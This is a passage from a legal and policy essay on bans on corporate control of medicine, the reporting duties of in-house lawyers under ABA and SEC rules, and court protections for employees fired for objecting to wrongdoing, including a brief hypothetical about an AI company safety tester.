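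Oregon leaves enforcement to the people the law protects. An early draft of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 951* (2025) made violations an unlawful trade practice, which the state could have pursued, but the version that came out of committee dropped this provision. Some lawyers' summaries still list the Attorney General as an enforcer. Patients cannot sue under the law. A doctor can sue only if she has lost money or property, and the clause allowing her to sue refers to a management company that has a contract with her or her practice, so she may have to sue the company that runs her payroll.

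### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026 PeaceHealth, a nonprofit hospital system, said it would replace Eugene Emergency Physicians, the local group that had staffed its emergency departments in Lane County, Oregon, for 35 years. The new provider was Lane Emergency Physicians, owned by one Illinois doctor affiliated with ApolloMD, a Georgia management company. The Eugene doctors sued in April. Elliott, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws*, describe the Eugene doctors' claim that Lane Emergency Physicians was a front, and that ApolloMD was already recruiting its doctors and setting their pay.

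The hearing showed that ApolloMD and Lane had no written contracts with each other. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, said this allowed ApolloMD to hide its control, and called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink" that did not comply with Oregon law. *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026), by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against private equity in health care, reports that PeaceHealth reversed course in early May. PeaceHealth later signed a three-year agreement with the Eugene doctors covering two of the three hospitals.

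The new law clearly helped them, though it is hard to know how much. All 41 of the group's doctors and physician assistants had agreed not to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days, more than 6,800 people had signed a petition, and the governor had asked PeaceHealth to reconsider. PeaceHealth might have backed down without a lawsuit because its hospital risked having no emergency doctors in June. But the suit forced ApolloMD's managers to answer questions under oath, which revealed the missing contracts. If PeaceHealth had hired the new doctors itself, the rules on management companies would not have applied.

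California's Attorney General reached two settlements in 2026. Carbon Health agreed to pay $4.5 million over allegations that its management company controlled hiring, firing, pay, equipment and negotiations with insurers. The practices also had to borrow from the management company at above-market rates. Aspen Dental, which manages dental practices under a parallel ban, agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to consumers, and to accept 36 months of monitoring. The settlement bars it from hiring or evaluating clinical staff and from charging fees based on revenue. Both cases also involved claims of misleading consumers, and neither rested on SB 351 alone, so they show little about what the new law adds. Weintraub's *California’s SB 351 Becomes Law* (2025), another law firm's note, described the law to investors as "business as usual".

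### Does the ban protect patients?

Supporters mostly cite evidence about private equity. The California Attorney General's brief relies on studies that compare hospitals, nursing homes or practices that investors bought with similar ones that they did not. In a 2023 *JAMA* paper, Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared Medicare patients at 51 acquired hospitals with those at 259 matched ones, before and after the purchases. Hospital-acquired complications, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4 per cent relative to the comparison hospitals, or between four and five extra cases per 10,000 stays. The change in deaths within 30 days of discharge did not differ between the two groups. In a study of nursing homes, Atul Gupta and colleagues found an 11 per cent rise in deaths among short-stay Medicare patients.

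The brief also cites a study in which prices rose by 11 per cent after investors bought dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices, and another in which neonatology prices rose by 70 per cent. The broadest source, a review of 55 studies in eight countries, found higher costs for patients and insurers and mixed effects on quality, with more signs of harm than of improvement.

This is decent evidence that private equity ownership is often bad for patients and for whoever pays, but much weaker evidence for the ban. The strongest findings on patient safety come from hospitals and nursing homes, which Oregon's rules on management companies exempt and California's new law does not cover. The studies also compare owners rather than laws, and the brief cites no direct test of the ban, such as a comparison of similar patients in states with strict and lax bans, or before and after a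 state changed its rules.

Evidence on employment itself is less alarming. Kirstin Scott and colleagues compared about 800 US hospitals that switched to employing their doctors with about 2,000 that did not. They found no difference in deaths, readmissions, length of stay or patient satisfaction within two years of the switch. Hospital employment differs from control by investors who want to sell within a few years, but the result counts against the idea that a salary by itself corrupts a doctor's judgement. It also suggests that Illinois lost little by letting hospitals employ doctors.

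The ban is supposed to let doctors make the decisions they would have made without the company, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The Art Center case shows that a company can override a doctor even in a state whose ban is nearly a century old. By the time a court found that this had happened, the practice had a new owner.

### Objections to the ban

Economists have long suspected that the ban protects doctors' incomes from competition, and there is some historical evidence for this. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld the American Medical Association's conviction for breaking antitrust law by obstructing a Washington cooperative that paid doctors salaries to treat its members. A doctor who owns her practice also profits from unnecessary tests, so excluding lay owners does not remove the profit motive. The best reply, which the Attorney General made in 1982, is that a doctor-owner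 who orders those tests can lose her licence. That works only if medical boards punish overtreatment, and it doesn't explain why patients need doctors to own the buildings or the billing software. Both of the newer laws allow companies to sell such services.

A second worry is that the rules will make it harder for practices to raise money. DLA Piper warns that lenders may see a practice as riskier if the management company can't replace its owner, so loans will cost more and private investment may shrink. Bowman replies that companies can still invest as long as doctors make the decisions that affect patients. Henry (2026), in *Behind Oregon's first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine*, reports that private equity deals rose from 75 in 2012 to 484 in 2021. Most states had some form of the ban throughout, so the older bans did not deter much investment. This also suggests that they did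 not restrain investors very much. Oregon's stricter rules will not apply to most existing companies until 2029, so their effect on investment won't be known before then.

The complaint about uneven enforcement is harder to answer. North Carolina's medical board handles an estimated 30 to 40 cases a year that are mainly about corporate practice, while Oregon has no agency to bring cases under SB 951. In 2026 Vermont passed a law like California's and let clinicians sue, but similar bills recently failed in Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington. In September members of Congress, including Oregon's two senators, introduced a federal version of Oregon's ban, according to OPB's *Oregon lawmakers introduce federal bill to end ‘corporate America’s chokehold’* (2026). A national rule would at least treat doctors in different states alike.

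### Listing forbidden acts or declaring independence

A legislature can protect medical judgment by declaring it independent, as Illinois did for hospital doctors, or by listing powers the employer may not hold, as Oregon and California did. A declaration is easy to write and covers situations nobody foresaw. But enforcing it requires proof that the employer changed a particular decision, and a manager can usually do this without giving an order. If he cuts appointments to ten minutes, the doctor will order fewer tests.

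Contracts have the same weakness. Surrey's contract gave him authority over clinical decisions, including whom to discipline and fire, but another clause let the company replace him if it disliked how he used that authority, and that clause prevailed.

With a list, a regulator can read the management agreement and see who sets the schedules, without waiting for a patient to be injured. The company can check its own contracts, and a court can strike out an unlawful clause before anybody uses it. But companies can also use a list to see which methods to avoid, and then gain control in other ways. Neither state's list includes lending, yet the loans in the Carbon Health case gave the management company a good deal of power over the practices. Oregon covers this by also forbidding "de facto control" and saying that its list is not complete. Even that would have been hard to apply in Eugene if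 the judge had treated the missing paperwork as a lack of evidence against ApolloMD instead of a sign of concealment. A list works best when the company must also document its arrangements and submit them to someone who will review them.

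## Setting whom the employee serves, as company lawyers show

It is usually clear that an employed doctor must put her patient before her employer, but a company lawyer's client is her employer. The legal profession has had to work out how she can serve the company without simply obeying its managers, and where she can go when she disagrees with them. Anyone who designs a duty for another occupation faces the same choices.

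### The company is the client

The main American rule is the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023). The association (ABA) drafts model rules for lawyers, much as NCEES does for engineers. The rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and most states have done so with their own changes. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer employed by an organisation represents the organisation "acting through its duly authorized constituents", such as its directors, officers and employees. Managers therefore speak for the client without being the client themselves. If a manager's interests conflict with the company's, the lawyer must make clear that she does not represent him.

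It is hard for a company lawyer to serve the company rather than its managers, because a company can speak only through people, and the people she sees every day are the managers who set her pay. In *Duties to Organizational Clients*, the law professor William Simon (2016) uses the term "Managerialist Fallacy" for the habit of treating senior managers as the client.

The lawyer also may not decide for herself what is good for the company. Under the ABA's official comments, which ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024) reprints for company lawyers, she must accept most management decisions "even if their utility or prudence is doubtful". Serious risk alone does not make a decision her business. A manager can therefore order her to draft the sales contracts for a product she considers dangerous, if selling it is lawful.

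### A false report to a regulator

Suppose a company makes portable heaters and has told the federal product safety regulator that none caught fire in testing. One of its in-house lawyers finds laboratory records showing that four did. Lying to a federal agency is a crime.

Rule 1.13 requires her to act if she knows that somebody in the company is breaking the law in a matter related to her work, and the company could be held responsible. The violation must also be likely to cause the company substantial injury, such as a heavy fine. *Up the Ladder or Out the Door*, a guide to company lawyers' duties, notes that "knows" is a high threshold. A rumour about fires would not give her a duty under the rule, but the ABA's comments add that she cannot ignore the obvious.

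The lawyer would normally start with the product manager who wrote the report, since he may have misunderstood the law. If he accepts her advice and corrects the report, she can reasonably stop there. If he refuses, she must take the matter to someone above him. If the problem is serious or urgent enough, she can go to that person immediately.

For a junior lawyer the next person is usually the general counsel, who runs the legal department. If he tells her to leave the report alone, Rule 5.2 lets her obey if his order is a reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Whether the heaters "caught fire" might be arguable if they had only scorched their casings, but if the records describe flames, it is not arguable and his order does not excuse her. She then has to go past him to the chief executive and, if necessary, to the highest authority that can act for the company,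 which is ordinarily the board of directors or sometimes only its independent members.

The general counsel might threaten to fire her. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Rule 1.13 Likely Requires a Lawyer to Report Up an Instruction* considers a similar case in which a general counsel tells a lawyer to withhold evidence, and concludes that she must generally report him if he insists. A lawyer who reasonably believes she was fired for reporting up must also try to make sure the board knows. So a manager can't hide the problem from the board by firing her. She still loses her job, though, and courts disagree about whether she can sue.

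### If the board refuses

If the board corrects the report, the lawyer's duty ends. If it refuses, Rule 1.13 permits her to disclose the matter outside the company, but only if the conduct is clearly illegal and she reasonably believes that it is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially. She may then reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. Harm to the families who bought the heaters counts only to the extent that it also harms the company.

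Rule 1.6, a separate confidentiality rule, lets a lawyer protect the families by revealing what is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The conduct need not be illegal, and she does not have to go to the board first, though she should try to persuade the company to act if that is practicable. The comments treat later harm as reasonably certain if there is a "present and substantial threat" of it. Their example is a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The rule would probably cover heaters that catch fire in bedrooms, but probably not a defect that might hurt one customer in a million.

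Both rules allow her to tell the regulator but do not require her to. A company can also remove the permission in Rule 1.13 by choosing what it hires a lawyer to do, because that permission does not cover a lawyer hired to investigate the suspected violation or to defend the company against a claim about it.

Several jurisdictions allow even less disclosure. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* allows it only as far as the ordinary confidentiality rule does, and the D.C. Bar declined to expand disclosure for organisational clients. California now requires lawyers to report up within the organisation, where its old rule only allowed them to, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations*. But California did not adopt the ABA's special permission to report outside the organisation.

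### Independent advice and resignation

Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to use independent judgement and give candid advice, and allows her to raise moral and social considerations as well as legal ones. If the company had reported the fires truthfully and the heaters were legal to sell, she could still tell the board that selling them was wrong, but the board could sell them anyway.

Rule 5.4 resembles the corporate practice of medicine ban. It bars non-lawyers from owning for-profit law firms, and it forbids a lawyer who is paid by one party to serve "another" to let the payer direct her professional judgement. This helps a lawyer paid by an insurance company to defend one of its customers. It helps a company lawyer much less, because the employer who might pressure her is also her client.

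Under Rule 1.16, a company lawyer must withdraw if continuing would make her break the law or the professional rules. In 2023 the ABA added that she must also withdraw if a client persists in using her services for a crime or fraud after she has explained why she can't help. The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) reports that six jurisdictions have adopted similar changes, though the committee thinks lawyers already had these obligations. A lawyer may also withdraw over conduct she finds "repugnant".

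A lawyer in private practice can drop one client and keep the others, but a company lawyer has only one client. The heater lawyer may be able to withdraw from that matter and keep her other work, if the company agrees. If it insists that she help, she has to resign. Either way she avoids taking part in the crime, but the regulator still has a false report, and the company can give the file to a colleague. Under the ABA's comments, she may sometimes also need to announce her withdrawal and disown documents she prepared, which would at least warn whoever relied on them.

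### The SEC's stricter rule

After accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell securities to the public, to set minimum standards for their lawyers. The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), usually called Part 205, apply to lawyers who deal with the SEC for a company or advise on the company's SEC filings. Part 205 would cover the heater lawyer if the company's shares were publicly traded and she advised on an annual report that repeated the claim about fires.

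| | ABA Rule 1.13 | SEC Part 205 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Knowledge of a violation likely to injure the company substantially | Credible evidence that would lead any reasonable lawyer to think a material violation likely |
| Who hears first | Usually the person responsible, then a superior | The chief legal officer, alone or with the chief executive |
| Who must respond | Nobody in particular | The chief legal officer, who must inquire and tell her the result |
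| Last stop inside | The highest authority, usually the board | The audit committee, other independent directors or, if there are none, the board |
| Going outside | Optional, to prevent substantial injury to the company | Optional, to the SEC, mainly to prevent or repair substantial financial injury to the company or investors |
| Who enforces it | State disciplinary authorities | The SEC |

Part 205 covers breaches of securities law, breaches of directors' and officers' duties to the company, and similar violations of any federal or state law. The lawyer can skip the executives if reporting to them would be futile. The biggest improvement on Rule 1.13 is that a named person must respond. When an executive ignores a warning under Rule 1.13, the lawyer doesn't know whether he has looked into it. Under Part 205, she must go to the directors if he doesn't respond.

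The company can still satisfy her fairly easily. With the directors' consent, it can have another lawyer review her evidence, and its response is adequate if that lawyer advises that he could make a plausible defence. She could therefore have to stop even though the report was false. A junior lawyer only has to tell her supervisor, although she may go further if he does nothing.

Part 205 also lets a company set up a special committee of at least three directors, including a member of the audit committee and at least two who are not company employees. A lawyer who reports to it has done her duty and doesn't have to judge the company's response. The committee can notify the SEC, by majority vote, if the company doesn't act on its recommendations. This helps because directors risk less than an employee does by going to the regulator. But companies don't have to set up a committee, and one that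 exists may decide not to notify the SEC. Only the SEC can enforce Part 205, and it has seldom done so.

The SEC had proposed a stronger rule in November 2002. An outside lawyer who got no proper response about a continuing or imminent violation likely to cause serious financial harm would have had to withdraw, tell the SEC within one business day that she had done so for "professional considerations", and disown any misleading filing she had helped to prepare. An employed lawyer would not have had to resign, but would have had to stop work on the matter and disown the filing to the SEC. People called this a "noisy withdrawal" because it would warn the regulator without revealing what the client had said.

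Lawyers' groups objected that companies would stop confiding in people who might have to signal to the government. The SEC left the proposal out of its final rule, *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), and asked for views on a version in which the company, rather than the lawyer, would report the withdrawal. It never adopted either version. The proposal would have filled the largest gap in the system by settling what happens after the directors refuse. It was also better for employees than Rule 1.16, since it would have let them disown a filing without giving up their salaries.

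### Whether an employee can be independent

Germany requires an employer to guarantee a company lawyer's independence before she can practise as one. Section 46 of the Federal Lawyers' Act excludes anyone who must follow instructions that prevent them from analysing the law independently and advising on the individual case. The guarantee must exist both in her contract and in practice. The Munich bar (Rechtsanwaltskammer München) advises that independence must be an express term of the contract and publishes a model clause, the *Formulierungsvorschlag für eine Ergänzungsabrede zum Arbeitsvertrag betreffend die fachliche Unabhängigkeit der Berufsausübung*. Doerrenbaecher (2022) takes independence in practice to mean that the employer may not use employment law to punish her for exercising it.

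German courts have looked beyond the wording of the contract. The Hamburg bar (Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg) describes a 2020 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice held that a managing director's position ruled out his admission as a company lawyer, even though his contract promised that he would do his legal work independently. Shareholders of a German limited company can ordinarily give its managing directors orders, and the promise in his contract did not remove that power.

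Ordinary company guidelines are less of a problem. The Rechtsanwaltskammer München's *Erste Entscheidung des Bundesgerichtshofs zur Zulassung als Syndikusrechtsanwalt* recounts the case of a lawyer at a reinsurance company whose instructions referred to its settlement principles and agreed interpretations. The Cologne bar admitted him, and the state pension insurer sued, arguing that he wasn't independent. It lost, and the Federal Court of Justice refused it leave to appeal in *Fachliche Unabhängigkeit des Syndikusrechtsanwalts* (2017). Admitted company lawyers can leave the state pension scheme for their profession's own, which gives the insurer, an outside body, a financial reason to challenge sham independence. But the insurer checks when the lawyer applies for admission, so it is unlikely to notice if a manager pressures her five years later.

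The EU's highest court has been more sceptical. In 2003 European Commission officials searched the Manchester offices of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros for evidence of price-fixing or similar conduct. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and Akzo's competition law coordinator, who was a member of the Dutch bar. The companies argued that the emails were confidential legal advice. The coordinator's contract obliged Akzo to respect his independence, and Dutch rules provided an impartial way to settle disagreements between him and the company.

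In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the European Court of Justice held that confidentiality in the Commission's competition investigations covers only communications with outside lawyers. The court reasoned that an in-house lawyer cannot ignore his employer's commercial strategy, depends on his employer for his living and comes to identify with the company. It concluded that, whatever guarantees of independence he has, he is less able than an outside lawyer to deal with a conflict between his professional duties and his client's aims.

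The ruling has a narrow effect, and the judges found only that employed lawyers have less independence than outside ones. They cited no evidence about how either group behaves. A law firm that earns half its income from one client may be as reluctant to offend that client as an employed lawyer is to offend her employer. Sir Christopher Bellamy, then a consultant at the law firm Linklaters, objected in Counsel magazine that the in-house lawyer is often the main enforcer of competition law. He had a point, because an outside lawyer usually hears about a plan only if somebody asks her. But the judges were right that an employed lawyer who is promised independence still depends on her employer for her salary. Section 46 protects what a lawyer writes in her advice, though it gives her less help if the company reorganises her department and no longer needs her.

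### The price of confidentiality

The limits on reporting outside the company come mainly from the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. The ABA argues that clients who trust their lawyers will admit embarrassing facts, and that the lawyers can then talk them out of breaking the law. If the product manager had expected the heater lawyer to call the regulator, he might have kept the laboratory records from her, and the company would have lost a chance to correct its report.

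The only evidence for confidentiality in the ABA's comments is lawyers' experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given". Simon is sceptical of the case for confidentiality where the client is an organisation. One possible reason is that, under the ABA's own rule, the confidentiality belongs to the company. A new board could hand a manager's emails to a prosecutor without asking him, so he has less reason to be candid than a private client does. Still, weaker protection probably changes behaviour to some extent. After the Akzo ruling, one lawyer warned in Counsel that in-house lawyers would have to be very careful about what they wrote down.

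This arrangement can harm people outside the company. A fully informed board can choose not to tell customers about a problem, and the lawyer may warn them of a physical danger only if death or serious injury is reasonably certain.

### Serving the public instead

A safety tester at an AI company might find that a new model gives useful help with attacks on power grids, and her managers might accept her results but decide to release it anyway. If Rule 1.13 applied to her, she would have no duty to report the decision to higher management unless the release broke a law. Even then, the duty would depend on whether the release was likely to injure the company, and a profitable release might not injure it. She could take her concerns to the directors, but if they approved the release, she would have no one higher in the company to report to.

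A duty to the public would need a different trigger, such as a serious danger to people outside the company, whether or not anyone had broken the law. It would also need a lower standard than "reasonably certain", because test results usually show at most that a model makes some harm easier. Someone outside the company would also have to receive the engineer's report and be obliged to act on it. If the report were compulsory, her manager would have less reason to treat it as disloyalty.

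The argument for confidentiality is weaker for the engineer, because she learns much of what she knows by testing the model rather than from what managers admit to her. But managers could stop giving her early access to models or leave her out of meetings, so she would need a right to early access and to attend meetings.

Parts of the lawyers' system would transfer well to an AI company, including Part 205's requirement that a named executive investigate and reply, the route to independent directors, and a dismissed employee's right to tell those directors why she thinks she was fired.

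A company's board can decide what the company wants and instruct its lawyer, but the public can't instruct a safety tester. A tester who served the public would have to decide for herself what it needs, and two honest testers might disagree. A legislature that required testers to report dangers would therefore have to define those dangers quite narrowly, or it would be giving each tester the power to set public policy on AI.

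## Protecting the employee from dismissal

The lawyer in the heater example does what her profession requires when she goes past her general counsel to the board, but the company can still fire her. If it faces little penalty for doing so, it can replace her with someone who knows why she was fired and may be reluctant to object. US law mostly protects employees by letting them sue after they are fired. Some suits rely on the public-policy exception to at-will employment, which judges developed state by state, and others on federal statutes covering particular industries.

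### A doctor's objection to a drug

In 1975 Grace Pierce was the only doctor on a team at Ortho Pharmaceutical developing a liquid diarrhoea drug for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed it was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone but Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula. She objected, Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed her managers were about to demote her.

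The New Jersey Supreme Court created the state's public-policy exception to at-will employment in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Under this exception, an employer may not fire somebody for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Judges can find that mandate in legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics.

Pierce lost anyway. She had called saccharin controversial rather than harmful, and her lawyer conceded that the jury would hear no expert evidence of danger. No patient could have taken the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed tests on people. She also relied on the Hippocratic oath, but the court thought its promise to do no harm was too general to forbid research at that stage. The court warned of "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

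In that warning, the court confused protection from retaliation with a veto. If Pierce had won, Ortho would have owed her money but could have carried on with the drug. The court's point about cost was stronger, since a company that must compensate every professional who disagrees with it will hesitate to pursue research that is merely debatable. A dissenting judge accepted the new rule but thought Pierce deserved a trial. He cited detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Declaration of Helsinki, that bar doctors from taking part when the risks are unjustified. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on those codes.

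### An engineer who would not vouch for a fuel tank

Paul Lorenz ran research projects for the aerospace company Martin Marietta, which was designing equipment for NASA's space shuttle programme. He told his managers that their tests were inadequate, and then told NASA. When a senior official ordered him to change the minutes of a meeting with NASA, he refused, and his supervisor advised him to "start playing ball with management". Later his superiors pressed him to attest that some thin aluminium was good enough for a spacecraft's fuel tank. He refused because nobody had tested it properly, and said that signing would defraud NASA. In July 1975 the company laid him off, citing a lack of work.

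That is Lorenz's version, which the courts had to assume was true because the trial judge had ended the case before Martin Marietta presented its own evidence. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Martin Marietta Corp. v. Lorenz* (1992), the state recognised the public-policy exception and listed what an employee must show:

1. The employer told her to do something illegal as part of her job, or stopped her performing a public duty or exercising an important right as a worker.
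2. The act would have broken a specific statute on public health, safety or welfare, or undermined a clearly expressed public policy about her duties as a citizen or her rights as a worker.
3. The employer fired her for refusing.
4. The employer knew, or should have known, that she refused because she reasonably believed the order was illegal or violated such a duty or right.

The court added the last requirement itself, to separate conscientious employees from insubordinate ones and to give employers fair warning. An engineer who refuses an order should therefore say why, preferably in writing.

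Lorenz relied on the federal law against making false statements to a government agency, so his claim did not depend on proving that the aluminium would crack. In 1984 another Colorado employee lost his case after refusing to do something that he said broke safety regulations. The appeals court thought that the laws he cited were too broad and that federal workplace safety law already gave him a remedy. So an engineer with doubts about a lifting frame may be safer objecting that a certificate would be false than that the frame is dangerous, at least if the certificate is going to the government.

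By 1992, courts in 37 of the 47 jurisdictions that had considered the exception had accepted some form of it. New York and Florida were among the nine that refused. The ruling gave Lorenz only a new trial, more than 16 years after he lost his job.

### When a professional code counts

Diana Mariani, an accountant, sued Colorado Blue Cross and Blue Shield for firing her. She relied on the accountancy board's Rule 7.3, which forbids accountants to knowingly misrepresent facts. In 1996 the Colorado Supreme Court confirmed in *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* that such a rule could support her claim. The court wrote that an employee who must break her profession's rules or lose her job is in an "intolerable position".

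Colorado still uses these tests. In June 2026 its Supreme Court applied them in *Moreno v. Circle K Stores, Inc.* to a 72-year-old shop worker who said her employer had fired her for defending herself against an armed robber. The court accepted lawful self-defence as a ground for suing. It also restated when a code, regulation or statute is clear enough to support such a claim. The source must set out a concrete policy rather than an aspiration, make clear to employees what conduct is appropriate, and give employers sufficient notice. It must also protect the public rather than one person's private interests.

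A licensing board's rule against sealing unsafe plans would probably meet that standard, but an engineering code's general promise to put public safety first probably would not. A rule is more likely to meet it if the state has adopted the rule. Some states, such as Missouri, require this, but New Jersey does not.

New Jersey courts have not always protected employees who invoke a professional code. One supermarket wanted to close its pharmacy on the Fourth of July while the rest of the shop stayed open. Its pharmacist objected that a state regulation forbade this, and the pharmacy opened with somebody else on duty. The company fired him the next day. The trial judge threw out his suit, but the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court revived it in 1982 because the regulation and his professional code both served the public. A nurse who complained about care at a nursing home lost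 his suit under the state's whistleblower statute. He cited the American Nurses Association's code, but Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division's Decision To Toss Whistleblower Suit* reports that he lost partly because the code governed him and not the home. Under the part of the statute that covers patient care, the code has to bind the employer.

Most professional codes bind only individuals, which is a serious weakness. A legislature can avoid it by giving the company a matching duty, so that the company breaches its own duty if it orders an engineer to seal unsafe plans.

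### Company lawyers in Illinois

Roger Balla was general counsel of Gambro, which distributed kidney dialysis equipment in Illinois. In July 1985 its German affiliate warned that some dialysers, the filters that clean a patient's blood, did not perform as the package insert stated. Gambro's president rejected them after Balla told him to, but a week later agreed to take them for a customer "who buys only on price". Balla said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. Gambro fired him on 4 September. The next day he reported the shipment to the FDA, which seized it.

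In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that firing Balla, Gambro's in-house lawyer, appeared to violate a clearly mandated public policy, but refused to let him sue. Illinois's professional rules already required lawyers to reveal what was necessary to stop a client causing death or serious injury. The court reasoned that Balla therefore had no choice but to comply, and that the public was safe without giving him a remedy. It also feared that companies would confide less in lawyers who could sue them, and thought it wrong to make a client pay because its lawyer had obeyed professional rules.

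The argument that a duty to disclose makes protection unnecessary assumes that people always do their duty. A dissenting judge replied that lawyers with families to support are as capable as anyone of rationalising. The argument would also deny protection to witnesses, since the law obliges them to tell the truth, yet in 1959 a California court let a union employee sue after the union fired him for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The argument also fails where disclosure is optional. Illinois lawyers still had to reveal such dangers in 2012, according to an ethics opinion from the Illinois State Bar Association, but the ABA's model rule only permits disclosure, so fear of dismissal can affect a lawyer's choice.

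The worry about candour is more reasonable. The court admitted that Illinois companies already knew their lawyers might have to report them, so the risk to confidentiality wasn't new. But a lawyer who has to prove her case in court may disclose much more than she would in one call to the FDA.

Oddly, the ruling left Balla worse off because he was a lawyer. He was also Gambro's manager of regulatory affairs, a post that a non-lawyer had held before him. A non-lawyer fired for the same threat could probably have sued, but the court decided that Balla's two jobs overlapped too much to separate. Anyone who creates a professional duty for another occupation should therefore state that the duty does not replace the employee's ordinary remedies.

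Illinois has kept its position. Susan Ausman, a lawyer at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, lost her job in 2002. According to the ABA Journal, she believed the firm was retaliating against her for objecting to client ventures that might break SEC rules. The Illinois Appellate Court upheld the dismissal of her suit. The Association of Corporate Counsel notes that in 1997 the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey declined to follow Balla.

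### Company lawyers in California

Andrew Rose, an in-house lawyer, had worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics for 14 years when it fired him in 1991. He alleged that the real reasons included his investigation of drug use among employees and his advice that the company might owe hundreds of millions of dollars in back pay. The company argued that a client may dismiss a lawyer at any time for any reason. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court (Rose)* (1994), the California Supreme Court accepted that clients have this power but held that using it can cost them money. The court called resignation, Illinois's answer to the lawyer's dilemma, an "illusory" remedy, because a lawyer in mid-career with one employer would almost always keep quiet instead.

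A California company lawyer can sue if her employer fired her for obeying a compulsory professional rule. If the rule merely allowed what she did, she can sue only if a non-lawyer could have sued in the same situation and a rule or statute released her from confidentiality. The rule must protect the public, and a disagreement about policy is not grounds to sue. She must prove that she would have kept her job if not for a forbidden reason. Even if she wins, she can't get her job back. If she cannot prove her case without revealing privileged advice, the judge must dismiss it, but should first try measures such as sealed documents and private hearings.

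California's approach seems better because it gives the lawyer some protection while preserving most of what Illinois wanted to protect. But it works best for a lawyer who refuses to take part in wrongdoing. A lawyer who warns outsiders depends on California's confidentiality rules, which allow less disclosure than the ABA's.

Sanford Wadler's case shows what such a claim can be worth. He was the long-serving general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of scientific equipment. Early in 2013 he told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. Outside lawyers investigated and found no evidence, and the company fired him that June. Bio-Rad later produced a harsh performance review dated April, but the electronic file showed that it was created in July, after he was fired.

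In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad*, a federal jury in 2017 awarded Wadler $2.96 million in lost pay, which the Dodd-Frank Act doubled, and $5 million in punitive damages, for a total of nearly $11 million. In 2019 a federal appeals court removed the doubling, because the Supreme Court had held the year before that Dodd-Frank protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC. Wadler had reported to his board, as the legal profession's rules direct. The court also set aside the verdict under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that an anti-bribery statute was an SEC rule. It upheld the verdict on his judge-made California public-policy claim, which preserved almost $8 million of the award.

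### Who has to prove what

In most public-policy cases the employee carries the burden of proof throughout, although the employer holds most of the evidence about its motives. Several federal statutes shift part of that burden to the employer, including section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees of publicly traded companies, and section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects workers in the nuclear industry.

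| | Public-policy claim in Colorado | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Nuclear industry, section 211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee did | Refused an illegal order, performed a public duty or used a right as a worker | Reported what she reasonably believed was fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Reported a suspected nuclear safety violation, or refused to commit one after telling the employer why |
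| What she must prove about the reason | The employer fired her because of it | It was a contributing factor | It was a contributing factor |
| What the employer must then prove | Nothing | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | The same as under section 806 |
| Deadline | Set by state law | 180 days, to the Labor Department | 180 days, to the Labor Department |
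| When she can go to a federal court | Not usually, as this is a state claim | If the department has not finally decided after 180 days | If the department has not finally decided after a year |

The Supreme Court explained the "contributing factor" test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor twice that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew the reports. UBS fired him in February 2012, soon after giving him a good performance review. A jury found for him, but an appeals court ruled that he should have had to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show that reporting misconduct helped cause the firing, but not that her boss felt any hostility.

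Murray's victory did not end his case. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired him, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision in any way.

An employee can lose a valid claim by missing the filing deadline. Vera English, a laboratory worker at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained that colleagues were leaving uranium contamination on the work tables. When nothing changed, she marked the contaminated areas with red tape and left them for her supervisor to see. The company accused her of failing to clean up and fired her in 1984. A Labor Department judge found that GE had broken the law, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her complaint because she had missed the 30-day filing limit. In 1990 the Supreme Court let her pursue a claim under state law instead.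 Congress extended the deadline for nuclear workers' complaints to 180 days in 1992.

Nuclear workers have further protection because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, can fine a company for retaliating against them. This gives the employer a reason not to retaliate even if the employee can't afford to sue.

### Working a claim through

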